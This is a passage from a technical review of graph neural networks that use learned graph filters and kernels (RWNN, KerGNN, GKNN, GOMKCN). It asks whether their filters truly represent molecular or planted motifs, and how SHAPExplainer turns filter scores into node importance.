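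The derivation gives a reason to doubt that the model learned these shapes from the motifs. Without attributes, a filter affects the prediction only through its walk counts at lengths 1, 2 and 3. Training adjusts 15 edge weights, but all filters with the same three counts give the same loss, so training can't favour a filter with triangles over one without them that has the same counts. Training could favour uneven connections, which increase the number of longer walks, but it would do so whether or not the input contained a star.

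Small graphs also contain such shapes by chance. If each of the 15 possible edges in a six-node graph is present with probability one half, the graph contains an average of 2.5 triangles and 2.8 four-node cycles. Two triangles in a filter are therefore weak evidence that the filter matches the caveman graph.

Walk counts are a poor clue to the motif in these datasets. For example, a ring of eight nodes has 32 walks of length 2, while a random graph with eight nodes and eight edges has about 41. The large random graph around the motif has between 11,000 and 83,000, depending mostly on its size.

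The published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* raised related concerns. One reviewer objected that nobody had measured how similar the filters were to the motifs. Another pointed out that a learned filter could have an edge between every pair of nodes, which would make it hard to interpret. A third wanted to see the filters analysed on real data.

### Which patterns the kernel can recover

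To test the kernel more directly, Lee and colleagues trained filters without class labels to be as similar as possible to the graphs in a dataset, then checked whether the filters reproduced a known pattern. They compared RWNN's kernel with their own version, which requires the nodes to match at every step of a walk.

In one dataset, the nodes had two colours and every edge joined nodes of different colours. When training used only walks of length 2, RWNN's kernel never recovered the pattern, but the new kernel always did. Nodes two steps apart have the same colour in these graphs, so a filter with only one colour matches both ends of every such walk. With walks of length 3, both kernels always recovered the pattern.

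A harder dataset contained chains of triangles with two colour patterns. RWNN's kernel found neither pattern, even with four filters, and often gave every node the most common colour. The new kernel found both patterns 66% of the time with four filters, and 74% of the time with an added penalty for similar filters.

Lee and colleagues also used a dataset of identical, unlabelled graphs in which every node had three neighbours, as in the prism. They counted the edits needed to turn the learned filter into the correct graph. Filters learned with RWNN's kernel needed 4.4 edits on average, and giving every node a unique label didn't improve this. Filters learned with the new kernel and unique labels needed 3.9, which was better but still far from the correct shape.

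These filters were trained to resemble the data, not to separate classes. The results therefore show which shapes score highly under the kernel, but filters trained for classification could look different.

### Walk length on real data

Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis also measured accuracy on ten real datasets. The first five in the table contain molecules or proteins, and the others contain social networks.

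| Dataset | RWNN, length up to 1 | RWNN, up to 2 | RWNN, up to 3 | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.2% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 84.7% |
| D&D | 77.6% | 76.9% | 77.4% | 75.3% |
| NCI1 | 71.4% | 73.0% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| PROTEINS | 74.7% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 73.3% |
| ENZYMES | 56.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 47.8% | 48.8% | 47.8% | 48.5% |
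| REDDIT-BINARY | 90.4% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.4% | 56.1% |
| COLLAB | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 75.6% |

The best of the three RWNN versions was more accurate than GIN on five datasets and less accurate on the other five. The version with the shortest walks did best of the three on five datasets, which Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis found surprising. They suggest that longer walks may add no useful information on those datasets. Most of the differences between the versions are smaller than the variation between test splits.

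With walks of length 1, a filter acts only through its node features and the total edge weight between each combination of features. If these totals stay the same, it makes no difference whether the filter's edges form a ring, a chain or separate pieces. On datasets where such a model does as well as any, good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model uses the shapes in its filters.

The node features are also hard to read in these experiments. Before the comparison, a one-layer network converted each node's attributes into a new vector, with 16, 32 or 64 numbers for molecules and proteins. The filters' nodes are described by the same kind of vector, so they don't correspond directly to chemical elements.

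### KerGNN and the Weisfeiler–Lehman test

*KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) compares filters with the surroundings of each node instead of the whole graph. Its model, KerGNN, takes the subgraph containing a node, its neighbours and all the edges among them, and computes the kernel between this subgraph and every filter. It sums the responses for the different walk lengths, so each filter gives one number. With 32 filters, the node's new vector has 32 numbers.

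These vectors can serve as the node features for another KerGNN layer with its own filters. The readout works like GIN's.

Feng and colleagues designed KerGNN to distinguish graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, and therefore ordinary message passing, can't. The basic version of this test, 1-WL, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. It starts by giving each node a colour based on its label, or giving every node the same colour if there are no labels. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours had the same colours in the same numbers. If the graphs ever differ in how many nodes have each colour, they are different graphs. If the colouring stabilises first, the test can't tell them apart.

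The Weisfeiler-Lehman test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so the test gives all the nodes the same colour at every step. KerGNN can distinguish them because the subgraph it takes around each node includes the edges between neighbours. In the ring, this subgraph is a chain of three nodes with four walks of length 1, while in the triangles it is a whole triangle with six. A filter with a single edge has two walks of length 1, and multiplying the counts gives responses of 8 for the ring and 12 for the triangles.

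(The proof by Feng and colleagues suggests that a filter with one node could do this. That works only if the node has an edge to itself. Otherwise the filter has no walks longer than 0, and its response is 3 in both cases.)

Feng and colleagues' theorem states that a network of this kind can distinguish every pair of graphs that 1-WL can, and some that 1-WL can't. It assumes that no step merges inputs that should stay separate. To argue that KerGNN's kernel meets this condition, they describe a filter by a list of numbers that would give every subgraph a unique response, but they don't show that any small graph has that list. In the theorem, each update can also use the node's previous vector, which the published algorithm leaves out. In a molecule with only a nitrogen and an oxygen, both atoms have the same surroundings, so a KerGNN layer gives them the same vector.

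The advantage over 1-WL also depends on how far the subgraph around each node extends. If a graph contains no triangles, no two neighbours of a node are joined, so a subgraph of the node and its immediate neighbours contains no more information than 1-WL uses. Few molecules contain rings of three atoms. KerGNN therefore can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl if it uses only immediate neighbours. It can if the subgraphs extend to two bonds, because they then include a complete five-carbon ring in bicyclopentyl but no complete six-carbon ring in decalin. Feng and colleagues tried distances of one, two and three edges when tuning the model.

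### KerGNN's accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested KerGNN with one, two and three layers on eight datasets. They also tested a two-layer version with a "deep" random walk kernel, which has an extra trainable weight for each pair of nodes it compares.

| Dataset | GIN | KerGNN, 1 layer | KerGNN, 2 layers | KerGNN, 3 layers | KerGNN, 2 layers, deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D&D | 75.3% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
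| NCI1 | 80.0% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 82.8% |
| PROTEINS | 73.3% | 75.8% | 75.5% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| ENZYMES | 59.6% | 62.1% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 71.2% | 74.4% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 71.1% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 48.5% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 89.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 89.5% |
| COLLAB | 75.6% | 70.5% | 72.7% | 71.1% | 75.1% |

At least one version of KerGNN beat GIN on six of the eight datasets, though choosing the best of four versions after seeing the results favours KerGNN. The one-layer version beat GIN on five. On NCI1, one-layer KerGNN and GIN each took about 0.4 seconds per epoch, compared with 20 seconds for a network designed to exceed 1-WL by a different method.

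The one-layer model has the most readable filters and was the best version of KerGNN on three datasets, but on NCI1 it was 8.5 percentage points behind the version with two layers and the deep kernel. A drawing of that version's filters doesn't show the deep kernel's extra weights, so it leaves out part of what the model has learned.

Matching labels better hardly affected accuracy. When Lee and colleagues put their kernel into KerGNN, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 points on eight of ten datasets and fell on the other two. A model can evidently classify about as well with a kernel that ignores the middle of each walk, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well its filters represent whole patterns.

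The choice of kernel mattered more for counting shapes. With the new kernel and a learned rescaling of each walk length, the average error fell from 0.117 to 0.080 for triangles and from 0.215 to 0.188 for four-node cycles.

### Rings in the MUTAG filters

Feng and colleagues trained KerGNN on MUTAG to see what its filters looked like. They left the dataset out of the accuracy tests because it is small. To draw a filter, they used ReLU to remove unimportant edges and sized each node by its relative importance. The drawings don't show chemical elements.

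Most filters contained rings, and some contained several small connected rings. The rings didn't always have six nodes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the limit of eight nodes per filter. They concluded that carbon rings are important for mutagenicity. The model's output seemed to support this, because carbons where two rings meet had the highest values, and atoms in attached groups had lower values than the ring carbons.

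Feng and colleagues describe the MUTAG compounds as aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so both mutagens and non-mutagens have rings and nitro groups. The presence of either feature therefore can't separate the classes, though the number of nitro groups might. The number of rings or the way they connect could also matter, but a drawing of one ring doesn't show this.

Feng and colleagues also offer a more cautious reading, that the filters show characteristics common to the whole dataset. Their filters for REDDIT-BINARY, a dataset of online discussions, tended to look like stars, a typical shape in such networks. Describing a dataset is useful, but it doesn't explain why the model puts two molecules in different classes. The filter drawing also doesn't show whether a strong response makes the classifier more or less likely to predict mutagenicity. A simple check would be to compare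 each filter's responses in the two classes, then remove the filter and see which predictions change.

The ring-shaped filters may not respond to rings at all. If each atom's surroundings include only its immediate neighbours, an atom in a six-carbon ring appears as the centre of a small star with two or three arms. A filter with a ring would then be compared only with stars. The surroundings have to extend three bonds from an atom to include the whole six-carbon ring. Even then, a ring-shaped filter can be equivalent to one without a ring, as the carbon tetrachloride example shows.

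### Filters in deeper layers

In the first layer, a filter's node features can describe elements, unless the model first converts the atoms' features, as KerGNN optionally does. The node features of a second-layer filter describe responses to the first layer's filters. If the first layer has 32 filters, each node of a second-layer filter has 32 numbers, and a high fifth number means roughly "an atom whose surroundings respond strongly to filter 5".

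To understand that node, a user would have to know what filter 5 and the other 31 filters respond to. Any ambiguity in the first layer carries over to the second. If filter 5 responds equally to two different arrangements of atoms, the second layer can't distinguish them from that number. A third-layer filter describes the second layer's responses, which are themselves responses to the first layer's output.

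The edges of a deeper filter are also easy to misread. Each node in a second-layer filter stands for an atom together with its surroundings, so a triangle that looks like a ring of three atoms can involve many more. To show what the pattern represents, one could search the training data for atoms with similar vectors, as prototype models do, but the drawing would then no longer come directly from the filter.

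Lee and colleagues therefore regard the output of multi-layer models as uninterpretable, and use a single layer when they want filters that describe the data. On NCI1, where KerGNN needed three layers or the deep kernel to match GIN, using a single layer would lower accuracy.

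## Graph filters with discrete nodes and edges

The filters in RWNN and KerGNN are tables of continuous numbers, so drawing one as a graph requires deciding which edges to include. Suppose a filter has six carbon nodes and an edge of weight 0.4 between every pair. A drawing of the edges above 0.5 shows six separate atoms. A drawing of the edges above 0.3 shows five bonds at every carbon, although carbon forms at most four. Neither drawing shows a ring, yet under the random walk kernel this filter responds to every molecule exactly as a six-carbon ring does, because the weights at each node add up to 2, as they do in the ring.

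*Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary graphs as filters. In its model, GKNN, an edge is either present or absent, and each node has one label from a fixed list, such as the chemical elements in the dataset. A filter therefore can't contain a fractional bond, although it can still break the rules of chemistry. GKNN compares each filter with the neighbourhood of every node, adds up the responses over the nodes and passes the totals to an MLP. It works with any graph kernel, because training doesn't require the kernel to be differentiable.

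### Training by trial edits

Gradient descent can move an edge weight from 0.40 to 0.41, but an edge that is either present or absent has no such small steps. GKNN's first version therefore changes its filters by trial edits:

1. Pick an edit at random: add an edge, remove an edge or change a node's label.
2. Apply it to a copy of the filter and keep the largest connected piece.
3. Recompute the kernel responses for the graphs in the current training batch.
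4. Estimate how the loss would change, and accept the edit if the estimate is zero or negative.

The estimate is

$$\Delta = \sum_v \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial x(v)}\Big(K(M', N_v) - K(M, N_v)\Big)$$

Here *M* is the filter before the edit, *M*′ is the filter after it, *N*ᵥ is the neighbourhood of node *v*, and *x*(*v*) is the filter's response at *v*. The derivative comes from ordinary backpropagation through the MLP, which is differentiable even when the kernel isn't.

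Suppose a filter has a nitrogen, two oxygens and a carbon, with a single edge between the nitrogen and one oxygen. The largest connected piece is that pair, so the kernel uses only those two atoms. The proposed edit joins the nitrogen to the other oxygen, which turns the piece into a nitro group. With invented numbers for a batch of two molecules:

| Molecule | Change in loss per unit of response | Response before | Response after | Estimated change in loss |
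|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | −0.10 | 14 | 20 | −0.60 |
| Non-mutagen | +0.15 | 9 | 11 | +0.30 |
| Total | | | | −0.30 |

GKNN accepts this edit. If the non-mutagen's response had risen by 5 instead of 2, the total would have been +0.15 and the filter would not have changed.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the response. An edit can cause a large jump in the response, so the real loss may rise after an accepted edit. GKNN also accepts edits that change no response, such as relabelling the spare carbon in the example.

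Keeping the largest connected piece lets a filter grow or shrink during training. The user only sets a maximum number of nodes.

GKNN also learns which edits to propose. It treats the same estimate as a gradient for the probability of picking that edit, so an estimate of −0.30 makes GKNN more likely to propose the edit again. This matters because there are many possible edits. A six-node filter has 15 possible edges to add or remove, plus 36 possible label changes with the seven labels in MUTAG or 216 with the 37 labels in NCI1. Cosmo and colleagues report that accuracy tends to fall on datasets with many labels because the filters become harder to optimise.

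A later version of GKNN replaces the trial edits with probabilities. Each possible edge has a learned probability of being present, and each node has learned probabilities for its labels. The filter's response is an average over the graphs these probabilities can produce. A six-node filter has 32,768 possible sets of edges, so the model samples only the most likely graph and graphs that differ from it by one edge. During training, the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Cosmo and colleagues then used only the most likely graph for predictions, so the graph in the drawing is the one the trained model uses. The experiments below use this version.

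### The kernel determines what a filter means

A discrete filter is easy to draw, but much of the structure in the drawing may have no effect on the kernel's value. The Weisfeiler–Lehman (WL) kernel, for example, runs the colouring test on two graphs. For each colour, it multiplies the number of nodes with that colour in one graph by the number in the other, then adds up the products over all rounds.

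With nitromethane as the input and a nitro group as the filter, the starting colours are the elements. Nitrogen contributes 1 × 1 to the response and oxygen contributes 2 × 2. After one round, the oxygens still match because each has a single nitrogen neighbour, so they add another 4. The nitrogens no longer match, because only the one in nitromethane has a carbon neighbour. The total response is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

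The triangular prism and *K*₃,₃ have the same walk counts, and the WL kernel cannot distinguish them either when they have no labels. Every node in both graphs has three neighbours, so all the nodes share one colour in every round. A filter shaped like the prism would therefore give the same response to every input as one shaped like *K*₃,₃, even though both filters now have discrete edges.

A graphlet kernel compares graphs by counting small subgraphs. Each of the two six-node graphs contains 20 sets of three nodes:

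| Edges among the three nodes | Prism | *K*₃,₃ |
|---|---|---|
| three (a triangle) | 2 | 0 |
| two (a chain) | 12 | 18 |
| one | 6 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 2 |

If the kernel multiplies matching counts, a lone triangle gets a response of 2 from the prism and 0 from *K*₃,₃, while a three-node chain gets 12 and 18, respectively. With this kernel, the triangles in a drawing of the prism do affect the model's calculation.

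Counting three-node subgraphs doesn't distinguish every pair of molecules. Decalin and bicyclopentyl have equal counts because neither contains a triangle and both have the same numbers of atoms with two and three neighbours. Five-node subgraphs distinguish them because only bicyclopentyl has five-carbon rings. Cosmo and colleagues used five-node subgraphs on most datasets. But the classical graphlet kernel ignores labels, so under that kernel the chemical elements in a filter would not affect its responses.

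The WL kernel has a similar problem with ring sizes. If all nodes have the same label, a six-node ring responds exactly twice as strongly as a triangle to every input, because it has twice as many nodes of the same colour. The MLP can cancel that factor, so readers can infer little about what the model detects from the size of the ring in the drawing.

These limits apply more to the filters than to the input graphs. Like KerGNN, GKNN uses neighbourhoods that include the edges between a node's neighbours. A node and its three neighbours contain a triangle in the prism but form a star in *K*₃,₃. GKNN can therefore distinguish the two graphs as inputs even with the WL kernel, though it cannot distinguish them as filters.

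Cosmo and colleagues tested this ability on another pair of graphs that the WL test can't distinguish: two triangles joined by an edge, and a grid of two rows of three nodes. A GKNN trained with the WL kernel and one filter separated them. The learned filter was a triangle whether they allowed it three nodes or four. The triangle is the natural answer, but with four nodes a square would have given proportional responses and worked as well.

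### Labels for deeper layers

A GKNN layer gives each node a list of responses, one per filter, but most graph kernels need a single discrete label per node. Before the next layer, GKNN therefore clusters these lists with *k*-means, which assigns each one to the nearest of *k* centres, and uses the cluster number as the node's new label. In each training batch, *k*-means starts from the previous batch's centres so that the numbering stays consistent.

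If three atoms have responses of (4.0, 1.0), (4.2, 1.1) and (0.5, 3.0), the first two would probably get one label and the third another. A second-layer filter might then show a node of type 3 joined to a node of type 7. This label is simpler than KerGNN's list of numbers at each node, but the user still has to find out which atoms belong to types 3 and 7. The grouping also discards differences within a cluster, and two atoms with nearly equal responses can get different labels if they fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary.

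Grouping also complicates training, because Cosmo and colleagues don't pass gradients back through it. Instead, they connect every layer directly to the readout and train each layer's filters only through that connection. The first layer's filters are therefore not trained to produce responses that make useful labels for the second layer.

A single layer with larger neighbourhoods avoids these drawbacks. On PROTEINS, adding layers improved models that used only immediate neighbours but tended to worsen those with wider neighbourhoods.

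### Pushing filters to respond at different nodes

Cosmo and colleagues noticed that different filters can give similar responses at the same nodes. To discourage this, they added a term based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several probability distributions differ. For each filter *i*, the model divides its responses in a graph by their total to get a distribution *P*ᵢ over the nodes. With *m* filters, the divergence is

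$$\mathrm{JSD} = H\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i P_i\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i H(P_i)$$

where *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. (The formula in the paper has sums in place of these averages.) Training subtracts the divergence from the loss, so it favours filters that respond in different places.

For two filters applied to a molecule with four atoms, the divergence is 0 if both filters respond equally to the first two atoms and not at all to the others. If one filter instead responds only to the last two atoms, the divergence is 0.69, the maximum for two filters.

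The term uses responses that the model has already computed, so it adds little computation, and it raised accuracy on PROTEINS. Its drawback for readability is that it discourages the model from keeping separate filters for two useful patterns that occur at the same atom, such as a ring and the group attached to it. Dividing by the total also removes the strength of a response, so a filter that barely matches anything in a molecule can have the same distribution as one that matches it closely.

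In *Are Graph Attention Networks Able to Model Structural Information?*, Noravesh, Haffari and colleagues (2025) trained filters of this kind, with the same term, to predict molecular properties. They then gave the filters' responses to an attention network as extra node features. They warn that a few filters can't cover all the relevant structures, while many filters in a large set are highly correlated.

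### Accuracy and training time

Cosmo and colleagues compared GKNN with other models on the same data splits. PTC contains compounds tested for causing cancer in male rats.

| Dataset | GIN | RWNN | KerGNN | GKNN, WL kernel | GKNN, graphlet kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 78.1% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| PTC | 56.7% | 55.5% | 53.2% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| NCI1 | 78.6% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
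| PROTEINS | 71.0% | 74.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 71.1% | 69.9% | 67.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 46.9% | 46.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 45.7% |

With the WL kernel, GKNN was never more than about half a point behind RWNN or KerGNN, so making the filters discrete barely reduced accuracy. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between splits. GIN was clearly better on NCI1, the dataset with 37 labels.

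Training time is the larger drawback. An epoch took between 14 and 72 times as long as with GIN, depending on the dataset. On MUTAG, it took 10 seconds instead of 0.2. Training is slow because the model has to recompute the kernel for altered versions of each filter. The gap was smaller for prediction, which took 17 milliseconds per molecule compared with 3 for GIN. Proszewska and Siddharth found GKNN's explanations competitive with those of a post-hoc explainer applied to GIN, but they also name its limited scalability as a weakness.

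### Planted motifs and the filters learned on MUTAG

Cosmo and colleagues adapted the planted-motif test that Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis had used for RWNN. For each of five motifs, they built a dataset of 2,000 graphs from random graphs with 30 to 50 nodes. They made positive and negative examples as in the RWNN test, but built one of each from every random graph. Using the same random graph for both removes the variation in size that made walk counts a poor clue in the earlier test.

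For each motif, Cosmo and colleagues drew whichever of the model's eight filters responded most strongly. They found that it closely resembled the motif, with a few missing or misplaced edges, and that responses were highest around the planted motif. This is better evidence than two triangles in an RWNN filter, because the filters matched most of a motif's structure and responded in the right place. However, they judged the resemblance by eye, and for only one of the eight filters per motif.

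For MUTAG, they scored and ranked the filters by how much the classification loss rose when they set each one's response to zero. This connects a drawing to the model's performance, which KerGNN's drawings of rings did not do. But redundancy can distort this score, as it can distort necessity, because two filters that respond alike can both score low even if the model needs one of them. The score also doesn't show which class a filter supports.

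For each of the four highest-ranked filters, Cosmo and colleagues then showed the training molecule containing the node with the strongest response, and coloured each of its nodes by response. Bright atoms have neighbourhoods that resemble the filter. These molecules are the best matches in the training data, so the maps illustrate what a filter detects but don't explain a typical prediction. Cosmo and colleagues conclude only that the filters can "to some extent" be read as patterns that separate the classes.

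The filters were fairly stable. Two models trained from different random starting points learned similar top filters on both MUTAG and PTC. Node labels settled earlier in training than edges, probably because the labels affect the WL kernel more.

### Matching nodes one to one

*Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to continuous filters and changes how the kernel compares them with the input. The random walk kernel adds up similarities between all pairs of nodes, so one filter node can match many input nodes. The paper's model, GOMKCN, matches each filter node to at most one input node.

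GOMKCN describes each node by a subtree with several levels. Level 0 contains the node's own features, level 1 the sum of its neighbours' features, and level 2 the sum over all two-step walks from the node. The similarity between an input node *u* and a filter node *v* is

$$s(u,v)=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|f_u^{i}-f_v^{i}\|^2}{d\,\tau}\right)$$

where *f*ⁱ is the vector at level *i*, *t* is the last level, *d* is the number of features and τ sets how exact a match has to be. Each input node in turn takes the most similar filter node that is still free, and the response is the sum of the matched similarities.

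Suppose the filter is a nitro group plus one empty node, which makes it the same size as nitromethane. With *t* = 1 and τ = 1, the best matching is:

| Atom in nitromethane | Filter node | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| nitrogen | nitrogen | 1.72 |
| oxygen | oxygen | 2.00 |
| oxygen | oxygen | 2.00 |
| carbon | empty node | 1.43 |
| Total | | 7.15 |

A user could see from this table that the nitro group accounts for most of the response. But the result depends on the order of the atoms. If the method matches the carbon first, it pairs it with one of the filter's oxygens, with a similarity of 1.51. This leaves an oxygen in the molecule to match the empty node, and the response drops to 6.66. An exact algorithm would always find the best matching, but Wang and colleagues chose the faster method because current software doesn't run the exact one efficiently in parallel.

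To test GOMKCN's kernel, a six-node filter was trained to be as similar as possible to a random graph. The kernel recovered the graph's edges and node features, while training with the improved random walk kernel from Lee and colleagues pushed the filter towards having every possible edge. An extra edge can only add walks, so it never lowers the random walk score. In GOMKCN, each matched pair adds at most 1 to the score per level, and an edge that the input lacks reduces the match.

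Wang and colleagues infer from these results that subtree descriptions are unique for unweighted graphs with features between 0 and 1. The prism and *K*₃,₃ are a counterexample. If every node has the feature 1, the levels are 1, 3, 9 and so on at every node in both graphs, so this kernel can't separate them either. The carbon filter with weights of 0.4 also remains equivalent to a six-carbon ring. Wang and colleagues draw only edges above 0.5, so they would draw this filter with no edges.

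Wang and colleagues tested interpretability on 8,000 graphs, each combining a 25-node random graph with one of four motifs: a "book", a "diamond", a circle or an "email" shape. The motif determined the class. A model with four six-node filters classified every test graph correctly. The filters looked very similar to the motifs, and their responses were highest where the motifs were. The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and the model had as many filters as there were motifs.

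In another experiment, they planted ten copies each of four motifs in a graph of 1,000 nodes and trained eight filters, without class labels, to represent its most common patterns. Four filters matched the motifs. Of the four spare filters, three seemed to show chance patterns from the random part of the graph, and one resembled an incomplete motif. Without knowing which motifs had been planted, a user would have had trouble telling these four patterns from the real motifs.

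On real data, GOMKCN reached 67.0% on ENZYMES, compared with 53.0% for KerGNN and 52.2% for GIN. On REDDIT-BINARY, it reached 88.5%, compared with 76.2% for KerGNN and 90.2% for GIN. On the other four datasets, it was at most 1.8 points ahead of KerGNN. As in RWNN's experiments, a network first transformed the node features, so the filters' nodes didn't represent elements or other original labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GOMKCN mainly reveals structural patterns and leaves patterns in the node features implicit.

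## Turning filter and prototype scores into node importance

GKNN and GOMKCN can colour each node of an input graph by how closely its neighbourhood matches a filter. The colours show where the filter matched, but not why the graph got its label. GKNN passes each filter's total response to an MLP. A high total may raise the predicted class's score, lower it or have no effect, and this can depend on the other totals. With eight filters, the user gets eight coloured graphs and no rule for combining them.

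SHAPExplainer, which Proszewska and Siddharth introduced together with their evaluation, combines the filter scores into one score per node. It first uses Shapley values to estimate how much each filter's total contributed to the class score, then divides that contribution among the nodes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A member's value is the average increase in winnings when that member joins, taken over every possible joining order. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the idea to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the members and its output as the winnings. To leave an input out, it replaces that input with values from other examples and averages the resulting outputs.

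Suppose a model has two filters and gives a molecule a score of 0.7 for "mutagen". With one or both totals left out, the average scores are:

| Totals included | Average score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| filter 1 | 1.0 |
| filter 2 | −0.3 |
| both | 0.7 |

Filter 1 raises the score by 0.8 if it joins first and by 1.0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.9. Filter 2 changes the score by −0.5 or −0.3, so its value is −0.4. The baseline of 0.2 plus the two values gives 0.7. With *m* filters, the value of filter *i* is

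$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\Big(f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T)\Big)$$

where *T* runs over all sets of the other filters and *f*(*T*) is the average score when only the totals in *T* are included.

Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the output among the inputs has all three of these properties: the credits add up to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

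The calculation has to consider 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for *n* inputs, as *GNNShap* (2024) points out. That is nearly 17 million sets for one node in a 25-node graph but only 128 for one of eight filters, so starting from the filters takes much less computation than starting from the nodes. Proszewska and Siddharth nevertheless used Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that passes credit backwards through a network layer by layer. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classes its estimates as biased.

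### From filters to nodes

SHAPExplainer divides each filter's credit among the nodes in proportion to their responses. If *S*ᵥᵢ is the response of node *v* to filter *i*, and *z*ᵢ is the filter's total over the graph, the node's importance is

$$w_v=\sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{S_{vi}}{z_i}$$

Suppose the molecule has three nodes, with responses of (4, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 2) to the two filters. The responses total 6 for the first filter and 4 for the second.

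| | Share of filter 1's credit | Share of filter 2's credit | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node A | 4/6 of 0.9 = 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Node B | 1/6 of 0.9 = 0.15 | 2/4 of −0.4 = −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Node C | 1/6 of 0.9 = 0.15 | 2/4 of −0.4 = −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.50 |

Adding the baseline of 0.2 to the total again gives the score of 0.7. Nodes B and C counted slightly against the prediction because their match with filter 2 outweighed their weaker match with filter 1.

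The last two steps discard some of this information. SHAPExplainer applies a softmax to the three numbers, which gives 0.49, 0.26 and 0.26. This keeps their order but loses their signs, and even a node that contributed nothing would get a positive number. The result also depends on the scale of the class scores. If every importance were ten times as large, node A would get more than 99%.

A threshold then removes the lowest-scoring nodes, as it does for attention scores. A threshold of 0.6 removes B and C, which together make up 0.51 of the total, leaving node A as the explanation. A threshold of 0.2 removes nothing, so the explanation includes two nodes that counted against the class.

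Because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the threshold that gave the best match to the correct explanation, they also tested thresholds 0.1 lower and 0.1 higher. For KerGNN on BA-2motifs, the IoU fell from 0.33 to 0.26 at both. For XGKN, their own filter model, it fell from 0.50 to 0.49 at the lower threshold and to 0.38 at the higher one. They report that none of the differences was statistically significant. But a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives *p* ≈ 0.007 for the drop to 0.38, so the threshold may matter more than they suggest.

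### Different ways to reach the same total

The credits depend on which graphs serve as the comparison. For example, suppose the final step is linear and multiplies the first total by 0.3 and the second by −0.2, then subtracts 0.3. According to Lundberg and Lee, an input's SHAP value is then its weight times its difference from the average, provided the inputs are independent. If the comparison graphs have average totals of 3 and 2, the credits are again 0.9 and −0.4. If their average for filter 1 is 6 instead, its credit is zero, although the molecule and the model haven't changed.

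Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explain a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. A chemist could likewise answer different questions by comparing a mutagen with all molecules or only with those of a similar size.

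SHAPExplainer divides a filter's credit among nodes in proportion to their full responses, even though filter 1 received its 0.9 because its total exceeded the average by 3. The Rescale rule, which *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) analyses, instead divides credit in proportion to each input's difference from its baseline. If a typical node has a response of 1 to filter 1, only node A exceeds it, so node A would get the whole 0.9 under this rule instead of 0.6. Both divisions add up to 0.9, so we can't use the sum to judge which is better. The Rescale rule would need a typical response for each node, which is hard to define for graphs of different shapes.

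### Why the central node gets the credit

A kernel response describes a whole neighbourhood, but SHAPExplainer assigns it to the central node. This is convenient because each node has exactly one neighbourhood. The kernel returns a single number, so dividing it among the neighbourhood's nodes would require another rule.

The drawback is that the highlighted atom may not be part of the matching pattern. The table shows responses to a nitro-group filter in nitromethane, using a simple kernel that counts shared walks of length 1, matching atoms by element.

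| Atom | Neighbourhood of one bond | Neighbourhood of two bonds | Two bonds, only walks from the central atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Each oxygen | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Carbon | 0 | 8 | 0 |

If each atom's neighbourhood extends one bond, the nitrogen gets half the credit and the carbon gets none. If it extends two bonds, every neighbourhood covers the whole molecule, and the carbon gets a quarter of the credit, as much as the nitrogen, even though the filter contains no carbon.

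The last column follows XGKN, whose kernel counts only walks that start at the central node. Proszewska and Siddharth restricted the kernel this way so that a node's response would reflect its own importance. RWNN compares each filter with the whole graph, so it has no node-level responses to divide.

### When only the best match counts

Some models keep only the largest similarity instead of summing them all. SHAPExplainer then gives all of a filter's or prototype's credit to the best match. If the three-node model worked this way and the credits stayed the same, node A would get all 0.9 from filter 1, while B and C would tie for the −0.4 from filter 2.

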